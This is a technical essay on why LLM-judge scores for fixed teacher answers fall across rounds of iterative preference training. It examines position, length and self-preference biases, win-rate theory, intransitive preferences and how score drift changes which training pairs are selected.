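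The finding is still plausible. If a judge favors whichever answer comes first by 0.3 rubric points, a teacher answer that is two points better than the student's will win in either position, but one that is only 0.1 points better will lose when it comes second.

But the advantage in this example is 0.3 points in both cases, and only its effect on the verdict has grown. If the annotator subtracted a fixed amount from the last score, the teacher's average would not drift, however close the answers became. Closeness can lower the teacher's score only if the annotator ranks the answers before deriving scores from the ranking, for instance by reserving the 6 for the top-ranked answer.

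Suppose it does so, and the teacher loses one point whenever it loses a near-tie with a student answer. Suppose also that an annotator biased against the last position decides 80% of near-ties against the teacher, where an unbiased one would decide half. If near-ties occur on 10% of prompts in the first round and 40% in the second, the bias lowers the teacher's average score by 0.03 points and then 0.12. The difference of 0.09 points is about a quarter of the 0.37-point fall between the first two rounds of Rosset and colleagues' main run. A bias towards the last position would instead make the fall smaller.

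This explanation also implies that near-ties become rarer again once the student is clearly ahead, so the teacher should recover some of its loss. The average scores allow a rough check. Here a positive gap means that the teacher scores higher than the student:

| Run | Gap, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | Teacher's score, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rosset and colleagues, full procedure | 1.53 / 0.01 / −0.66 | 4.99 / 4.62 / 4.59 |
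| Rosset and colleagues, teacher-preferred pairs only | 1.53 / −0.09 / −0.34 | 4.99 / 4.77 / 4.87 |
| Tsai and colleagues, Llama | 1.58 / −0.01 / −0.26 | 4.86 / 4.42 / 4.26 |
| Tsai and colleagues, Mistral | 1.55 / 0.70 / 0.53 | 5.03 / 4.63 / 4.66 |

All four teachers lose points as the gap narrows in the second round. After that, only the restricted run shows the expected pattern, in which the teacher's score is lowest when the averages are closest and then partly recovers. In the full procedure and the Llama run, the teacher's score keeps falling after the student overtakes the teacher. In the Mistral run, the teacher's score rises slightly while the gap is still narrowing. The average gap is a rough guide, because a student can match the teacher on average while being far better on some prompts and far worse on others.

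### Six candidates instead of two

Most of this research uses pairs of answers, and position has more opportunities to matter in a list of six. Shi and colleagues also tested four judges on lists of three, asking them to choose the best answer as each candidate took every position once. A judge counted as consistent only if it picked the same winner in every order. This standard is harder to meet with longer lists because they require more orders. If each new order had an independent 10% chance of changing the original winner, the judge would be consistent on 90% of pairs, 81% of lists of three and 59% of lists of six, even though the underlying bias was the same. Consistency rates for lists of different lengths are therefore not directly comparable.

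*Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) tested several list lengths in recommender systems, where a model ranks items such as products for a user. Input order could affect both the scores and the final ranking. Preferences between individual items could remain unstable even when each position received an equal share of the recommendations. An annotator could likewise show no average preference for early or late answers and still treat many teacher answers differently because of their position.

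The format of the annotator's reply also affects position bias. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared ways of judging a list and found the most position bias when the judge produced the list directly and the least when it used an intermediate step. Tsai and colleagues' scores-only prompt is closer to the direct method. The justifications that Rosset and colleagues required might make their annotator less sensitive to order, but the same 2025 paper found that removing written reasoning from pairwise judgements reduced the most extreme cases of position bias, so the evidence does not favour either prompt.

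### Longer student answers

The student's answers changed in length much more than the teacher's score did. Rosset and colleagues report three rounds for each of two runs, but both runs start from the same student, which leaves five distinct sets of scored answers. In order of average student length, they are:

| Student's answer length (words) | Teacher's score | Student's score | Run and round |
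|---|---|---|---|
| 162 | 4.99 | 3.46 | Both runs, first |
| 256 | 4.87 | 5.21 | Restricted, third |
| 359 | 4.77 | 4.86 | Restricted, second |
| 361 | 4.59 | 5.25 | Full, third |
| 671 | 4.62 | 4.61 | Full, second |

The teacher's score falls almost every time the student's answers get longer. Its rank correlation with the student's answer length is −0.9, where −1 would be a perfect inverse order. Its rank correlation with the student's score is weaker, at −0.6. In both the second and third rounds, the teacher also scored lower in the run whose student wrote longer answers. Harder prompts can't explain these differences if the two runs used the same prompts.

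Five points can suggest a link but are too few to test it. If length and teacher score were unrelated, an order at least this close to perfectly inverse would still arise in 5 of the 120 possible arrangements, or about 4%. That calculation assumes the five sets are independent, although later students descend from earlier ones, and it isn't adjusted for the many other variables that could be tried besides length.

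Length alone can't explain the series of teacher scores. In two rows, the students' answers are practically the same length, at 359 and 361 words, but the teacher's scores differ by 0.18 points, almost half of the entire range. In the full procedure, the student's answers shrank from 671 to 361 words between the second and third rounds, but the teacher's score didn't recover at all.

The Mistral run in the 2026 study is similar. The student's answers grew from an average of 806 characters to 2,049 and then 2,951. The teacher's score fell by 0.40 points after the first increase and rose by 0.03 after the second. This may be because the student's answers were shorter than the teacher's at first and longer from the second round on. If the annotator scores mainly by which answer is longer, exceeding the teacher's length would affect the teacher's score more than further growth would.

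The teacher answers in that run were also longer each round, averaging 1,148, 1,253 and 1,446 characters, a 26% increase from the first round to the third. No one rewrote them, but each round used different prompts, and those in the third may have been harder or called for more detail. An annotator applying the rubric's concision requirement might also score longer answers lower. The average quality *q̄* in the opening formula may therefore not have been constant.

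### Length bias against a rubric that asks for concision

*Verbosity bias*, or length bias, is a tendency to favour longer answers even when they are not clearer or more accurate. The rubric, however, requires concision, so an annotator that applies it strictly should not rate a shorter teacher answer lower when comparing it with padded student answers.

Length can therefore lower the teacher's scores only if the annotator rewards it despite the rubric and that reward lowers the scores of shorter answers in the same query. Better student answers can expose real gaps in the teacher's answer, but padding can also make the teacher's answer seem incomplete if the annotator mistakes length for coverage.

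Simple length bias doesn't easily explain the second round of the 2024 study. The student with 671-word answers scored 4.61 and the one with 359-word answers scored 4.86, so GPT-4 Turbo did not reward longer answers overall. Yet the teacher scored lower beside the longer answers than beside the shorter ones. The annotator may have penalised the longer answers for wordiness while also using their extra content to find fault with the teacher's, but we can't tell from average scores.

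Evidence on GPT-4o's length bias is mixed. Tsai and colleagues used it as the judge on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares two answers to each of 805 prompts. The benchmark reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which uses a regression to estimate the result if the answers were equally long. The fully trained Llama student, whose answers averaged 3,786 characters, dropped from 48.3% to 45.3% after this adjustment. The untrained 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whose answers averaged 1,873 characters, rose from 39.9% to 41.4%. Both changes are consistent with GPT-4o favouring longer answers.

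In a separate run of the same procedure, by contrast, the adjustment raised the win rate from 41.8% to 43.9%, even though the answers averaged 5,324 characters. The researchers did not validate the regression for such long answers, and a few extremely long outputs can inflate an average. Still, these numbers do not support the idea that the annotator rewards every extra word by a fixed amount. They are also only indirect evidence about the annotator's scores, because they come from pairwise verdicts made without the six-point rubric.

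Longer student answers could also lower the teacher answer's score by strengthening a bias against late answers. When the teacher answer came last, about 4,000 characters of Mistral's answers preceded it in GPT-4o's query in the first round, and almost 15,000 in the third. Shi and colleagues found that text length had only a weak effect on position bias, which makes this explanation less likely, though their judges compared far fewer answers at once.

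### A student that writes like its annotator

In every run with published teacher scores, the annotator is also the teacher. The query doesn't reveal which model wrote which answer, but a model may still give higher scores to text that resembles its own. Tsai and colleagues adjusted for this *self-preference* by requiring a student answer to lead the teacher's by only one point, instead of the usual two, to be preferred.

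Suppose the annotator adds up to 0.5 points for resemblance to its own writing. The teacher answer always receives the full 0.5. The student's answers receive 0.1 points in the first round and 0.4 after training has made them more like the annotator's writing. The gap between teacher and student scores shrinks by 0.3 points through style alone.

However, the teacher still receives its full 0.5 points, so its score stays the same if the annotator scores each answer on an absolute scale. It falls only if the annotator scores the answers relative to each other, through a contrast effect. With the contrast coefficient of 0.25 used earlier, the student's extra 0.3 points would lower the teacher's score by 0.075, about a fifth of the 0.37-point fall. A real improvement of 0.3 points in the student's answers would lower it by the same amount, so we can't tell from the teacher's score whether the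 student became better or merely more familiar to the annotator.

The training data can move the student towards the teacher's style, because a GPT-4o answer was the preferred one in 23–67% of each round's new pairs in the 2026 study. The Mistral run had the highest share in its first round and the lowest in its third, so this effect should have been strongest early on, when the teacher's score fell most.

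The restricted run in the 2024 study counts against this explanation. Its student trained only on pairs in which the teacher answer was preferred, so it should have come to resemble the teacher at least as much as the student in the full procedure did. If resemblance lowers the teacher's score, the teacher should have scored lower in the restricted run, but it scored 0.15 points higher in the second round and 0.28 higher in the third. This evidence isn't decisive, because training on a preference pair also pushes the student away from its own rejected answer and doesn't necessarily make it copy the teacher. Neither group measured how similar the student's writing became.

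### Bias towards familiar text or towards better answers

Self-preference is hard to measure. Zheng and colleagues could not determine whether their judges had it, because they had little data and the differences were small. They also note that a controlled test would have to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which is not easy.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) later studied judges that favour students trained on data from a related model. Tsai and colleagues report its main result as an average leakage score of about 24% when the judge and the data generator are the same model, and about 3–9% when they only belong to the same family. The training rounds are similar, because the student learns from the annotator's answers and the same annotator then scores it. The percentages measure favouritism towards such students in other experiments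 and can't be converted into rubric points, but they make it plausible that a student can inherit some of the advantage that a model gives its own text.

A judge may also favour the style of capable models. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) examined pairs of answers to mathematical problems in which exactly one answer was correct. The judges did well when the stronger model had given the correct answer, but when the weaker model had given it, their accuracy was often below 20%. The researchers suspect that stronger models write more convincingly, which misleads the judge when they are wrong.

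If that is right, a student could gain points by learning to sound competent, even if it sounds nothing like the annotator. This would look like self-preference whenever the annotator is a strong model. The experiment used problems with definite answers, which made it possible to identify the judges' mistakes. Doing so is much harder for most of the open-ended requests in UltraFeedback.

However, a model that favours its own answers may be right, because a strong model often writes the best answer in a comparison. Tsai and colleagues cite *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) for the point that scores alone cannot separate bias from a real difference in quality. The same applies to a student that picks up the teacher's habit of checking a calculation or answering the question in the first sentence, because its answers become both better and more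 like the teacher's.

### Different predictions for the same fall

The three biases should cause losses on different prompts. If position is the cause, the teacher should lose most where its answer and the best student answer are close in quality, and least where either is clearly ahead. Whether position hurts or helps the teacher also depends on where its answer appears in the query. An annotator that disfavours the last position should score the same teacher answer higher when it comes first, and randomizing the order should remove the drift due to position.

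If length is the cause, the teacher answers' scores should fall as the student's answers get longer, regardless of the training round. They should fall most where the student's answers have grown longer without improving, and recover when the teacher answers are shown beside shorter student answers of the same quality. Changing the teacher answer's position in the query should have little effect on its score.

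If the teacher's scores fall because the student's answers come to resemble the annotator's, the size of the fall should depend on which model is the annotator. With the same six answers in each query, a model unrelated to the teacher should lower the teacher's scores less over the rounds than the teacher's own model does. The fall should be largest where the student's wording has come closest to the annotator's, even if the student's answers have not become longer or better. If the annotator scores the teacher's answers without the student's answers in the same query, the student's growing resemblance to the annotator can't lower the teacher's scores.

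## Preference as a win rate against a moving opponent

Contrast effects, position bias and length bias are all faults in scoring. The theory behind Direct Nash Optimization offers a more benign explanation, because in that theory a fixed answer can lose value simply because the student improves. Rosset and colleagues define the reward of an answer as its expected win rate against the current student:

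$$r_t(x,y)=\sum_{y'}\mathcal{P}(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\pi_t(y'\mid x)$$

Here 𝒫(*y* ≻ *y*′ | *x*) is the probability that the annotator prefers *y* to *y*′ as an answer to the prompt *x*, and π*ₜ*(*y*′ | *x*) is the probability that the student in round *t* writes *y*′. The sum runs over every answer the student could write. Because *y*′ comes from a different student in each round, the reward for the teacher answer *y* can fall even though *y*, the prompt and the annotator's preferences stay the same.

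### One teacher against three students

The Bradley-Terry model makes this concrete. It gives each model a strength *s*, and the teacher's chance of winning is σ(*s*_teacher − *s*_student), with the same function σ as in the DPO formula. Let the teacher's strength be 0 throughout, while the student improves from −1.5 to −0.5 and then to 0.2:

| Round | Student's strength | Teacher's lead | Teacher's win rate |
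|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Second | −0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Third | 0.2 | −0.2 | 45% |

The teacher's win rate falls by 37 percentage points although its answers stay the same. The decline steepens as the student approaches the teacher's strength, because win rates respond most to a change in strength when opponents are evenly matched. The student's first improvement lowers the teacher's win rate by about 20 points per unit of strength, and the next lowers it by about 25.

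### Comparisons reveal only differences

Adding 100 to every strength in the example leaves the win rates unchanged. A teacher of strength 100 and a student of strength 98.5 are still 1.5 apart, so the teacher still wins 82% of the time. Comparisons therefore determine strengths only up to an added constant, and someone has to choose the zero point.

A falling win rate therefore can't show which side changed. A drop from 82% to 62% fits a student that gained 1.0 in strength, a teacher that lost 1.0, or a student that gained 0.5 while the teacher lost 0.5. The annotator's opinion of the teacher's text might have changed even though the text is fixed, so holding the teacher's strength at zero may not be justified. Comparing the student's old and new answers would help separate these cases. If the student gained 1.0, its new answers should win 73% of the time, and if only the teacher's strength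 fell, they should win half the time.

The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because answers to different prompts are never compared with each other. The teacher's average strength on one set of prompts therefore can't be compared with its average on another. Each round uses its own prompts, so win rates alone can't show whether the teacher wrote weaker answers to the third set than to the first. A rubric score is supposed to measure answers to all prompts on a common scale.

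In theory, the student can learn without that level. The exact update multiplies each answer's probability by exp(*r*ₜ/η), up to a constant. This has the same form as the solution behind DPO, with the current student as the reference and a number η in place of β. If η is 0.2 and two answers have rewards of 0.8 and 0.4, the ratio of the better answer's probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 7.4. Rewards of 0.6 and 0.2 have the same effect, so lowering every answer's reward equally doesn't change the update.

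However, a stronger student lowers some rewards more than others. Two fixed answers with strengths of 1 and 0 have win rates of 92% and 82% against the first student in the table, a gap of about 11 points before rounding. Against the third student, their win rates are 69% and 45%, a gap of 24 points. The answers and their order are unchanged, but the difference between their rewards has more than doubled.

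### Whether the scores behave like win rates

Rosset and colleagues propose estimating each answer's reward as the share of the other five answers in the query that it beats. The six answers form fifteen pairs, each with one winner, so their shares always average one half, however good the answers are. If the teacher's share falls by 20 percentage points, the five student answers must gain 20 points between them, an average of 4 each. If the annotator's scores were only rescaled win rates, the teacher's average would therefore fall five times as much as the student's rose, which can be checked against the scores.

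In the published scores for the 2024 study's full procedure, the student's average rose by 1.15 points in the first step, while the teacher's fell by 0.37, about a third as much. The average over all six answers rose from 3.72 to 4.61 and then to 5.14. In the runs by Tsai and colleagues, it rose from 3.54 to 4.48 with the Llama student and from 3.74 to 4.22 with Mistral. A purely relative scale can't produce such a rise, so the annotator must be applying some standard from outside the query.

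Rosset and colleagues also report how many of the five student answers beat the teacher answer on an average prompt:

| Round | Student answers ahead of the teacher's | Share of the five | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 10% | 4.99 |
| Second | 1.22 | 24% | 4.62 |
| Third | 1.90 | 38% | 4.59 |

The share rises by about 14 percentage points in each step, but the teacher's score falls by 0.37 points in the first and only 0.03 in the second. If its score followed its win rate, the two falls should be similar. Ties complicate this comparison because the table doesn't show how their number changed. They must be common in the third round, when the student's average score is 0.66 points above the teacher's although fewer than two of its five answers win. Still, the teacher's rank among the six answers clearly worsened in the last step while its score hardly moved.

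### The absolute and the relative reading

The procedure, like the scores, mixes relative and absolute standards. The published algorithm ranks the six answers by pairwise win rate and selects pairs that lie far apart in the ranking, with no minimum level of quality. In the experiments, Rosset and colleagues set a threshold of five points because they wanted preferred answers to be "high quality in an absolute sense". They justify a smaller margin for preferred student answers by noting that the teacher rarely scores below five, which treats the teacher's level as fixed on the scale. Tsai and colleagues call the scores a proxy for the win-rate ranking and keep the same threshold.

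If the annotator's scores measure absolute quality, the falling teacher scores are a warning that either the later prompts were harder for the teacher or the annotator's standard has changed. The rubric's wording and the threshold both support reading the scores as absolute.

If the annotator scores answers relative to the student's, the fixed teacher answers should score lower as the student improves, and the fall is no evidence against the annotator. The description of side-by-side scoring as a "best-effort general preference model" suggests this reading. But five points would then mean something closer to "better than most of what the student currently writes" than to "entirely correct", the rubric's definition, and the threshold would apply a different standard in every round.

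The rising average rules out a purely relative scale, and a purely absolute scale remains possible only if the prompts explain the whole change in the teacher's scores.

### Preferences that form a cycle

The Bradley-Terry model at least gives every answer a strength, even if the zero point is arbitrary. Some preferences don't allow that. Imagine an annotator that compares two answers on three criteria and prefers the one that is better on two of them:

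| Answer | Correctness | Coverage | Concision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| C | Worst | Best | Middle |

An annotator might compare answers on correctness, coverage and concision, and prefer whichever answer wins on two of the three. If A beats B on correctness and coverage, B beats C on correctness and concision, and C beats A on coverage and concision, the preferences are *intransitive*. No set of scores can reproduce them, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The annotator here applies sensible criteria consistently, without mistakes or position bias.

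A fixed answer's reward depends on the answers it is compared with. Suppose the annotator always prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The teacher answer is A, and the student writes B 80% of the time and C 20%, so the teacher's reward is 0.8. If training reverses those proportions, the reward drops to 0.2, but the new student wins only 20% of its comparisons with the old one, counting a tie as half a win. A falling teacher reward therefore doesn't prove that the student has improved, even by the annotator's own preferences.

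Intransitivity was one of the main reasons Rosset and colleagues defined rewards as win rates. Yet their practical procedure can't represent a cycle among the answers to a query, because the annotator gives each of the six answers a single number, and numbers can always be ranked, apart from ties. If the annotator would have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in separate comparisons, the six scores would not show it. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how the procedure handles intransitive preferences, so its advantage here remains theoretical.

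### Cycles in the verdicts of AI judges

Cycles do occur when AI judges compare answers in pairs. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used answers from 20 models to the AlpacaEval prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, twice per order, and the researchers averaged the results. They then chose sets of three models with larger or smaller differences in performance and counted the prompts on which the three verdicts contradicted one another:

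| Gap between best and middle model | Gap between middle and weakest model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| Large | Small | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| Small | Large | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| Small | Small | 8.45% | 20.87% |

For GPT-4 Turbo, contradictions were about twice as common when all three models were close as when they were far apart. GPT-3.5 Turbo contradicted itself on more than a fifth of prompts regardless of the gaps. Deciding all three comparisons by coin toss would produce a cycle in two of the eight possible outcomes, or 25%, so GPT-3.5 Turbo was not far from chance. Xu and colleagues suspect that it couldn't tell the answers apart and followed its biases.

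Position bias explains only part of the problem. For the stronger judges, averaging over both orders worked better than choosing an order at random, with reductions of 17–44%. Some contradictions remained after this correction.

The finding for GPT-4 Turbo matters for the later rounds, when the student has caught up with the teacher. Six answers contain 20 sets of three, so a rate of 3.98% per set would give an average of 0.8 cycles per query, and a rate of 8.45% would give 1.7. These numbers are only illustrative, because five of the six answers come from the same student and may be even closer to one another, and because the annotator scores all six together instead of comparing pairs. But they suggest that the single order given by the scores becomes more arbitrary as training proceeds.

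Preferences can also contradict the Bradley-Terry model without forming a cycle. If a judge prefers A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, the model predicts that it prefers A to C 99% of the time. A judge that prefers A to C only 55% of the time still has a consistent order, but no set of strengths fits its verdicts. Xu and colleagues measured such deviations by predicting each of the three probabilities from the other two. On their scale, where zero is a perfect fit, GPT-4 Turbo scored between 0.11 and 0.14 and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 0.26. The win rates in the table of three students are therefore idealised, even for a good judge.

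Xu and colleagues found no cycles when they compared whole models by win rates averaged over many prompts, but the rankings still depended on the opponent. GPT-4o ranked above an earlier GPT-4 Turbo when the fixed opponent was Llama 3 70B, and below it when the opponent was Claude 3 Opus. With Llama as the opponent, GPT-4o led by only one percentage point, 68% to 67%, so chance could explain the reversal. Ranking the models by comparing them all with one another, instead of with a single opponent, raised the rank correlation with human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%.

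### How much the choice of opponent matters

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that varied the opponent systematically. Five open-weight judges each compared every pair of 22 models on all 750 prompts of the Arena-Hard-v2.0 benchmark, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. The researchers then ranked the models using only the comparisons with one model, the *anchor*, and checked how well this ranking matched the one from all pairs.

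With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a model of middling strength. The ranking it produced had a Kendall correlation of 0.957 with the full ranking, so about 5 of the 231 model pairs were in the wrong order. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model in the set, with a correlation of 0.818 and about 21 pairs in the wrong order. The choice of anchor also changed agreement with human rankings by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. The best and worst judges differed by only 0.18 when they compared all pairs.

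Very strong and very weak anchors distinguish poorly between models because nearly every opponent gets the same result against them. OpenAI's o3 beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts can't be used to rank the other models. With o3 as the anchor, an average pair of models got different verdicts on only 45% of prompts, compared with 61% with the smaller o3 Mini. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting a 55% win rate between two models takes 617 prompts on which their verdicts differ. Getting that many with o3 as the anchor would take 1,372 prompts in total, almost twice as many as the benchmark has.

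This is strong evidence that a result depends on the opponent, but much weaker evidence of intransitivity. Even when a judge's preferences are perfectly consistent, comparisons against an opponent that always wins provide little information. The researchers assume that transitivity holds well enough on average, though not on every prompt.

Their results also give a reason for the moving opponent in Direct Nash Optimization. They recommend an anchor close in ability to the models under comparison, which means changing it as those models improve. The current student always meets this condition for its own answers, but a fixed teacher doesn't. In the first round, the teacher beats the student so often that comparisons with it do little to separate better student answers from worse ones. Comparisons with the current student stay informative, but rewards from different rounds no longer share a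 scale.

### When scores and comparisons disagree

If each answer had a single underlying level of quality, scoring answers alone and comparing them in pairs should rank them in the same order, apart from noise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Wang and others that found discrepancies between the two methods, along with violations of transitivity.

The largest run in the 2024 study is a more direct example. Rosset and colleagues evaluated its students on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and on MT-Bench, where the judge scores each answer on its own from 1 to 10. From the end of the second round of training to the end of the sixth, the raw win rate on AlpacaEval doubled from 16.9% to 34.4%, while the average MT-Bench score fell slightly from 7.42 to 6.97. The comparisons alone would suggest a large improvement that the scores don't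 show.

Another of their experiments showed the same conflict. A student trained once on the combined preference pairs from all three rounds had a lower win rate on AlpacaEval than one trained round by round (18.3% vs. 25.0%), but a higher score on MT-Bench (7.70 vs. 7.48).

The two benchmarks differ in more than the method of judging. MT-Bench adds a follow-up to each question, and AlpacaEval has ten times as many prompts, which is why Rosset and colleagues trust it more. Longer answers could also have inflated the raw win rate. A clean test would have one judge compare the same answers in pairs and also score each one alone. Until someone does this for the teacher answers, it remains possible that they win fewer comparisons but keep their scores when the annotator sees them alone, as the relative reading predicts.

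### What a Nash equilibrium settles

The theory defines the best student as a *Nash equilibrium*, which here means a student that wins at least half of its comparisons with every competitor. This definition works even when preferences form cycles. In the cycle of A, B and C, a student that always writes A loses to one that always writes C. A student that writes each of the three a third of the time can't lose on average. An opponent that writes only one of the three wins a third of the comparisons, loses a third and ties a third, which is a win rate of one half if a tie counts as half a win.

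This definition doesn't require scores, a zero point or a consistent order. It also sets a minimum size for the fall that the theory implies. If the teacher is among the competitors, its win rate against the equilibrium student is at most 50%, however good its answers are. A teacher whose win rate starts at 82% must therefore fall by at least 32 percentage points by the time the student reaches equilibrium.

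The teacher's win rate need not fall in every round. Rosset and colleagues prove that an exact update produces a student that wins at least half of its comparisons with its predecessor. As Tsai and colleagues stress, this guarantee doesn't extend to comparisons with a fixed teacher. Suppose the teacher wins 60% against the old student, and the new student wins 65% against the old one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the teacher would win only 45% against the new student. If preferences don't follow that model, the teacher's win rate could rise to 70%, even though the new student usually beats the old one.

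The guarantee of reaching the equilibrium also applies less directly to the experiments than one might expect from the method's name. It covers a mixture of the students from all rounds, and neither group evaluated that mixture. It also assumes exact updates, whereas the practical procedure uses a few sampled answers, rubric scores and a threshold. Tsai and colleagues state that the practical version does not inherit the theoretical guarantees.

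An equilibrium also doesn't establish that the answers are good. If every available answer to a medical question is wrong, there is still a student that no competitor beats. If the annotator prefers confident wrong answers to cautious correct ones, the equilibrium student will give confident wrong answers. The definition turns a set of preferences into a goal for training, but it doesn't establish whether those preferences are valid.

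The preference function 𝒫(*y* ≻ *y*′ | *x*) is assumed to depend only on the prompt and the two answers being compared, so the reward changes from round to round only because the opponents change. Side-by-side scoring may break this assumption, because the other four answers in the query can influence how the annotator ranks the two. Those answers come mostly from the student, so training would then change the preference function as well as the opponents.

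The simple contrast effect described earlier does no damage because it shifts the scores without changing the order of the answers, so every comparison still has the same winner. The game changes only if the other answers in the query reverse a preference. For example, an annotator might prefer a detailed answer when the other answers are brief, because it stands out as thorough, but prefer a brief answer when the others are detailed, because the details have become repetitive.

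A student trained by this annotator could alternate between brief and detailed answers, because the annotator rewards detail while the student writes briefly and rewards brevity once the student has learned to write in detail. The annotator may have no preference at some mixture of the two styles, but the convergence proof doesn't show that training would reach that mixture, because the proof assumes the same preference function in every round.

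## How shifted scores change the training pairs

The student learns only from preference pairs, so a lower score for a teacher answer affects training only if it changes which pairs form or which answer in a pair is preferred.

In the 2026 study, the preferred answer needs a score of at least five points and a two-point lead, or a one-point lead when a student answer beats the teacher's. Rosset and colleagues accept a one-point lead whenever the preferred answer comes from the student, even if the rejected one does too.

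### One prompt scored three ways

Suppose the teacher answer and one student answer both score 5, and the other four student answers score 4, 4, 3 and 3. The table shows the pairs that form under the 2026 rule, first with these scores, then if only the teacher loses a point, and finally if all six answers lose one:

| Teacher's score | Student scores | Teacher preferred over student | Student preferred over teacher | Student preferred over student |
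|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second case, lowering only the teacher's score by a point removes both pairs that favoured the teacher and adds one that trains the student to avoid answers like the teacher's. In the third, lowering every score equally leaves the ranking the same as in the first, but no answer reaches five points, so the prompt produces no pairs. Under the 2024 rule, the first two cases would each have four pairs between student answers instead of two, but lowering the teacher's score would have the same effect.

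The same fall in the teacher's average score can have a large effect on the training pairs or none, depending on where the individual scores started. A drop from 6 to 5 removes the pairs in which the teacher outscored a student answer with 4 points, and adds a pair for every student answer with 6. A drop from 5 to 4 removes all remaining pairs that favour the teacher and adds a pair for every student answer with 5. A drop from 4 to 3 changes nothing.

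The effect can be largest late in training, when several student answers score well. If all five student answers and the teacher's answer score 5, no pairs form. If the teacher's answer scores 4 instead, the prompt yields five pairs, each with the teacher's answer as the rejected one. None of these pairs would form under a two-point margin, so relaxing the margin to correct for self-preference makes the pairs more sensitive to a drop in the teacher's score.

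### The cost of losing pairs

If every score drops by one point, the only pairs at risk are those whose preferred answer has exactly 5 points. For example, if the teacher's answer has 6 points and no student answer has more than 4, all five pairs remain after the drop.

A preferred answer can only have 5 or 6 points, so the average score of the preferred answers gives the share of pairs whose preferred answer has exactly 5. In the Llama run, this average was 5.74 in the first round and 5.62 in the other two. If the average was taken over pairs, the share was 26% in the first round and 38% in the later rounds. A further one-point fall in every score would have removed all of these pairs.

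Losing that many pairs might do little harm. Tsai and colleagues raised the minimum margin from one point to five, which cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%, with no steady decline. In another set of runs, a student trained on 6,733 pairs reached 44.9%, and one trained on 68,524 reached 43.9%. These were single runs, and the margin experiment capped the number of training steps, so the largest data sets could not have their full effect. Still, nothing in these results suggests that the number of pairs limited the win rate.

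If the annotator lowers all its scores equally, the pairs that still pass a fixed threshold may be better ones, because their answers would have scored higher before. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference data, compared pairs with similar margins but different absolute scores. Students trained on pairs whose preferred answer scored at least 8 did 9.35 points better overall than those trained on pairs whose preferred answer scored 6 or less. But prompts on which no answer reaches the threshold drop out of the training data. If these are mostly difficult prompts, the student trains more on easy ones.

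Some developers still use fixed score thresholds to select training pairs. For the models in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), a judge scored the helpfulness of several answers per prompt from 1 to 10. The developers paired the best answer with the worst if the best scored above 6 and led by at least two points. If every score fell by one point, this rule would remove every pair whose best answer had scored 7.

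A selection rule can avoid this problem by using only relative scores. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) recommends taking the highest-scoring answer to a prompt as the preferred one, and an answer two standard deviations below that prompt's average as the rejected one. If every score drops by the same amount, the average drops by that amount too and the standard deviation stays the same, so the rule selects the same pair. However, the paper used 200 answers per prompt. With six answers, one can be two standard deviations below the average only if the other five have nearly identical scores. A purely relative rule also accepts the best of six bad answers, which the five-point threshold is meant to prevent. It also doesn't help when only the teacher's score falls, because that changes the ranking.

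The margin has a similar weakness to the threshold. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) warns that margins based on numerical ratings can be noisy and inconsistently calibrated across annotators. It instead infers margins from judgments about which of two preferences is stronger. The same concern applies to a single annotator if a two-point lead means something different in the third round than in the first.

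### Pair counts by round

All three full runs show a large shift away from the teacher. The counts cover only new pairs, and the rounded Llama figures follow from the published shares:

| Run | Preferred over rejected | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosset and colleagues | Teacher over student | 30,700 | 20,300 | 7,100 |
| | Student over teacher | 4,200 | 19,400 | 32,400 |
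| | Student over student | 25,900 | 62,900 | 10,900 |
| Tsai and colleagues, Llama | Teacher over student | 25,093 | 12,852 | 6,057 |
| | Student over teacher | 2,373 | 11,342 | 7,602 |
| | Student over student | about 21,500 | about 14,100 | about 7,700 |
| Tsai and colleagues, Mistral | Teacher over student | 42,576 | 20,450 | 6,268 |
| | Student over teacher | 2,273 | 5,518 | 2,581 |
| | Student over student | 19,129 | 24,943 | 18,412 |

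In the 2024 run, the teacher answer was preferred in about half of the new pairs from the first round and 14% of those from the third. In the Llama run, this share fell from 51% to 28%.

The drop in the number of pairs could come from the student overtaking the teacher, but score drift would produce the same drop. Suppose the teacher's answer scores 5 and the student's scores 3, and the two form a pair. In a later round, a similar pair fails to form if the student's answer improves to 4, or if the student is no better but the teacher's answer now scores 4. The prompts also differ between rounds, so nobody can track an individual pair to see which score changed.

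The selection rule also favors pairs in which the student beats the teacher, because each prompt has five student answers but only one teacher answer, and a student answer needs a smaller lead than a teacher answer does. A larger number of student wins therefore doesn't show that the student is usually better.

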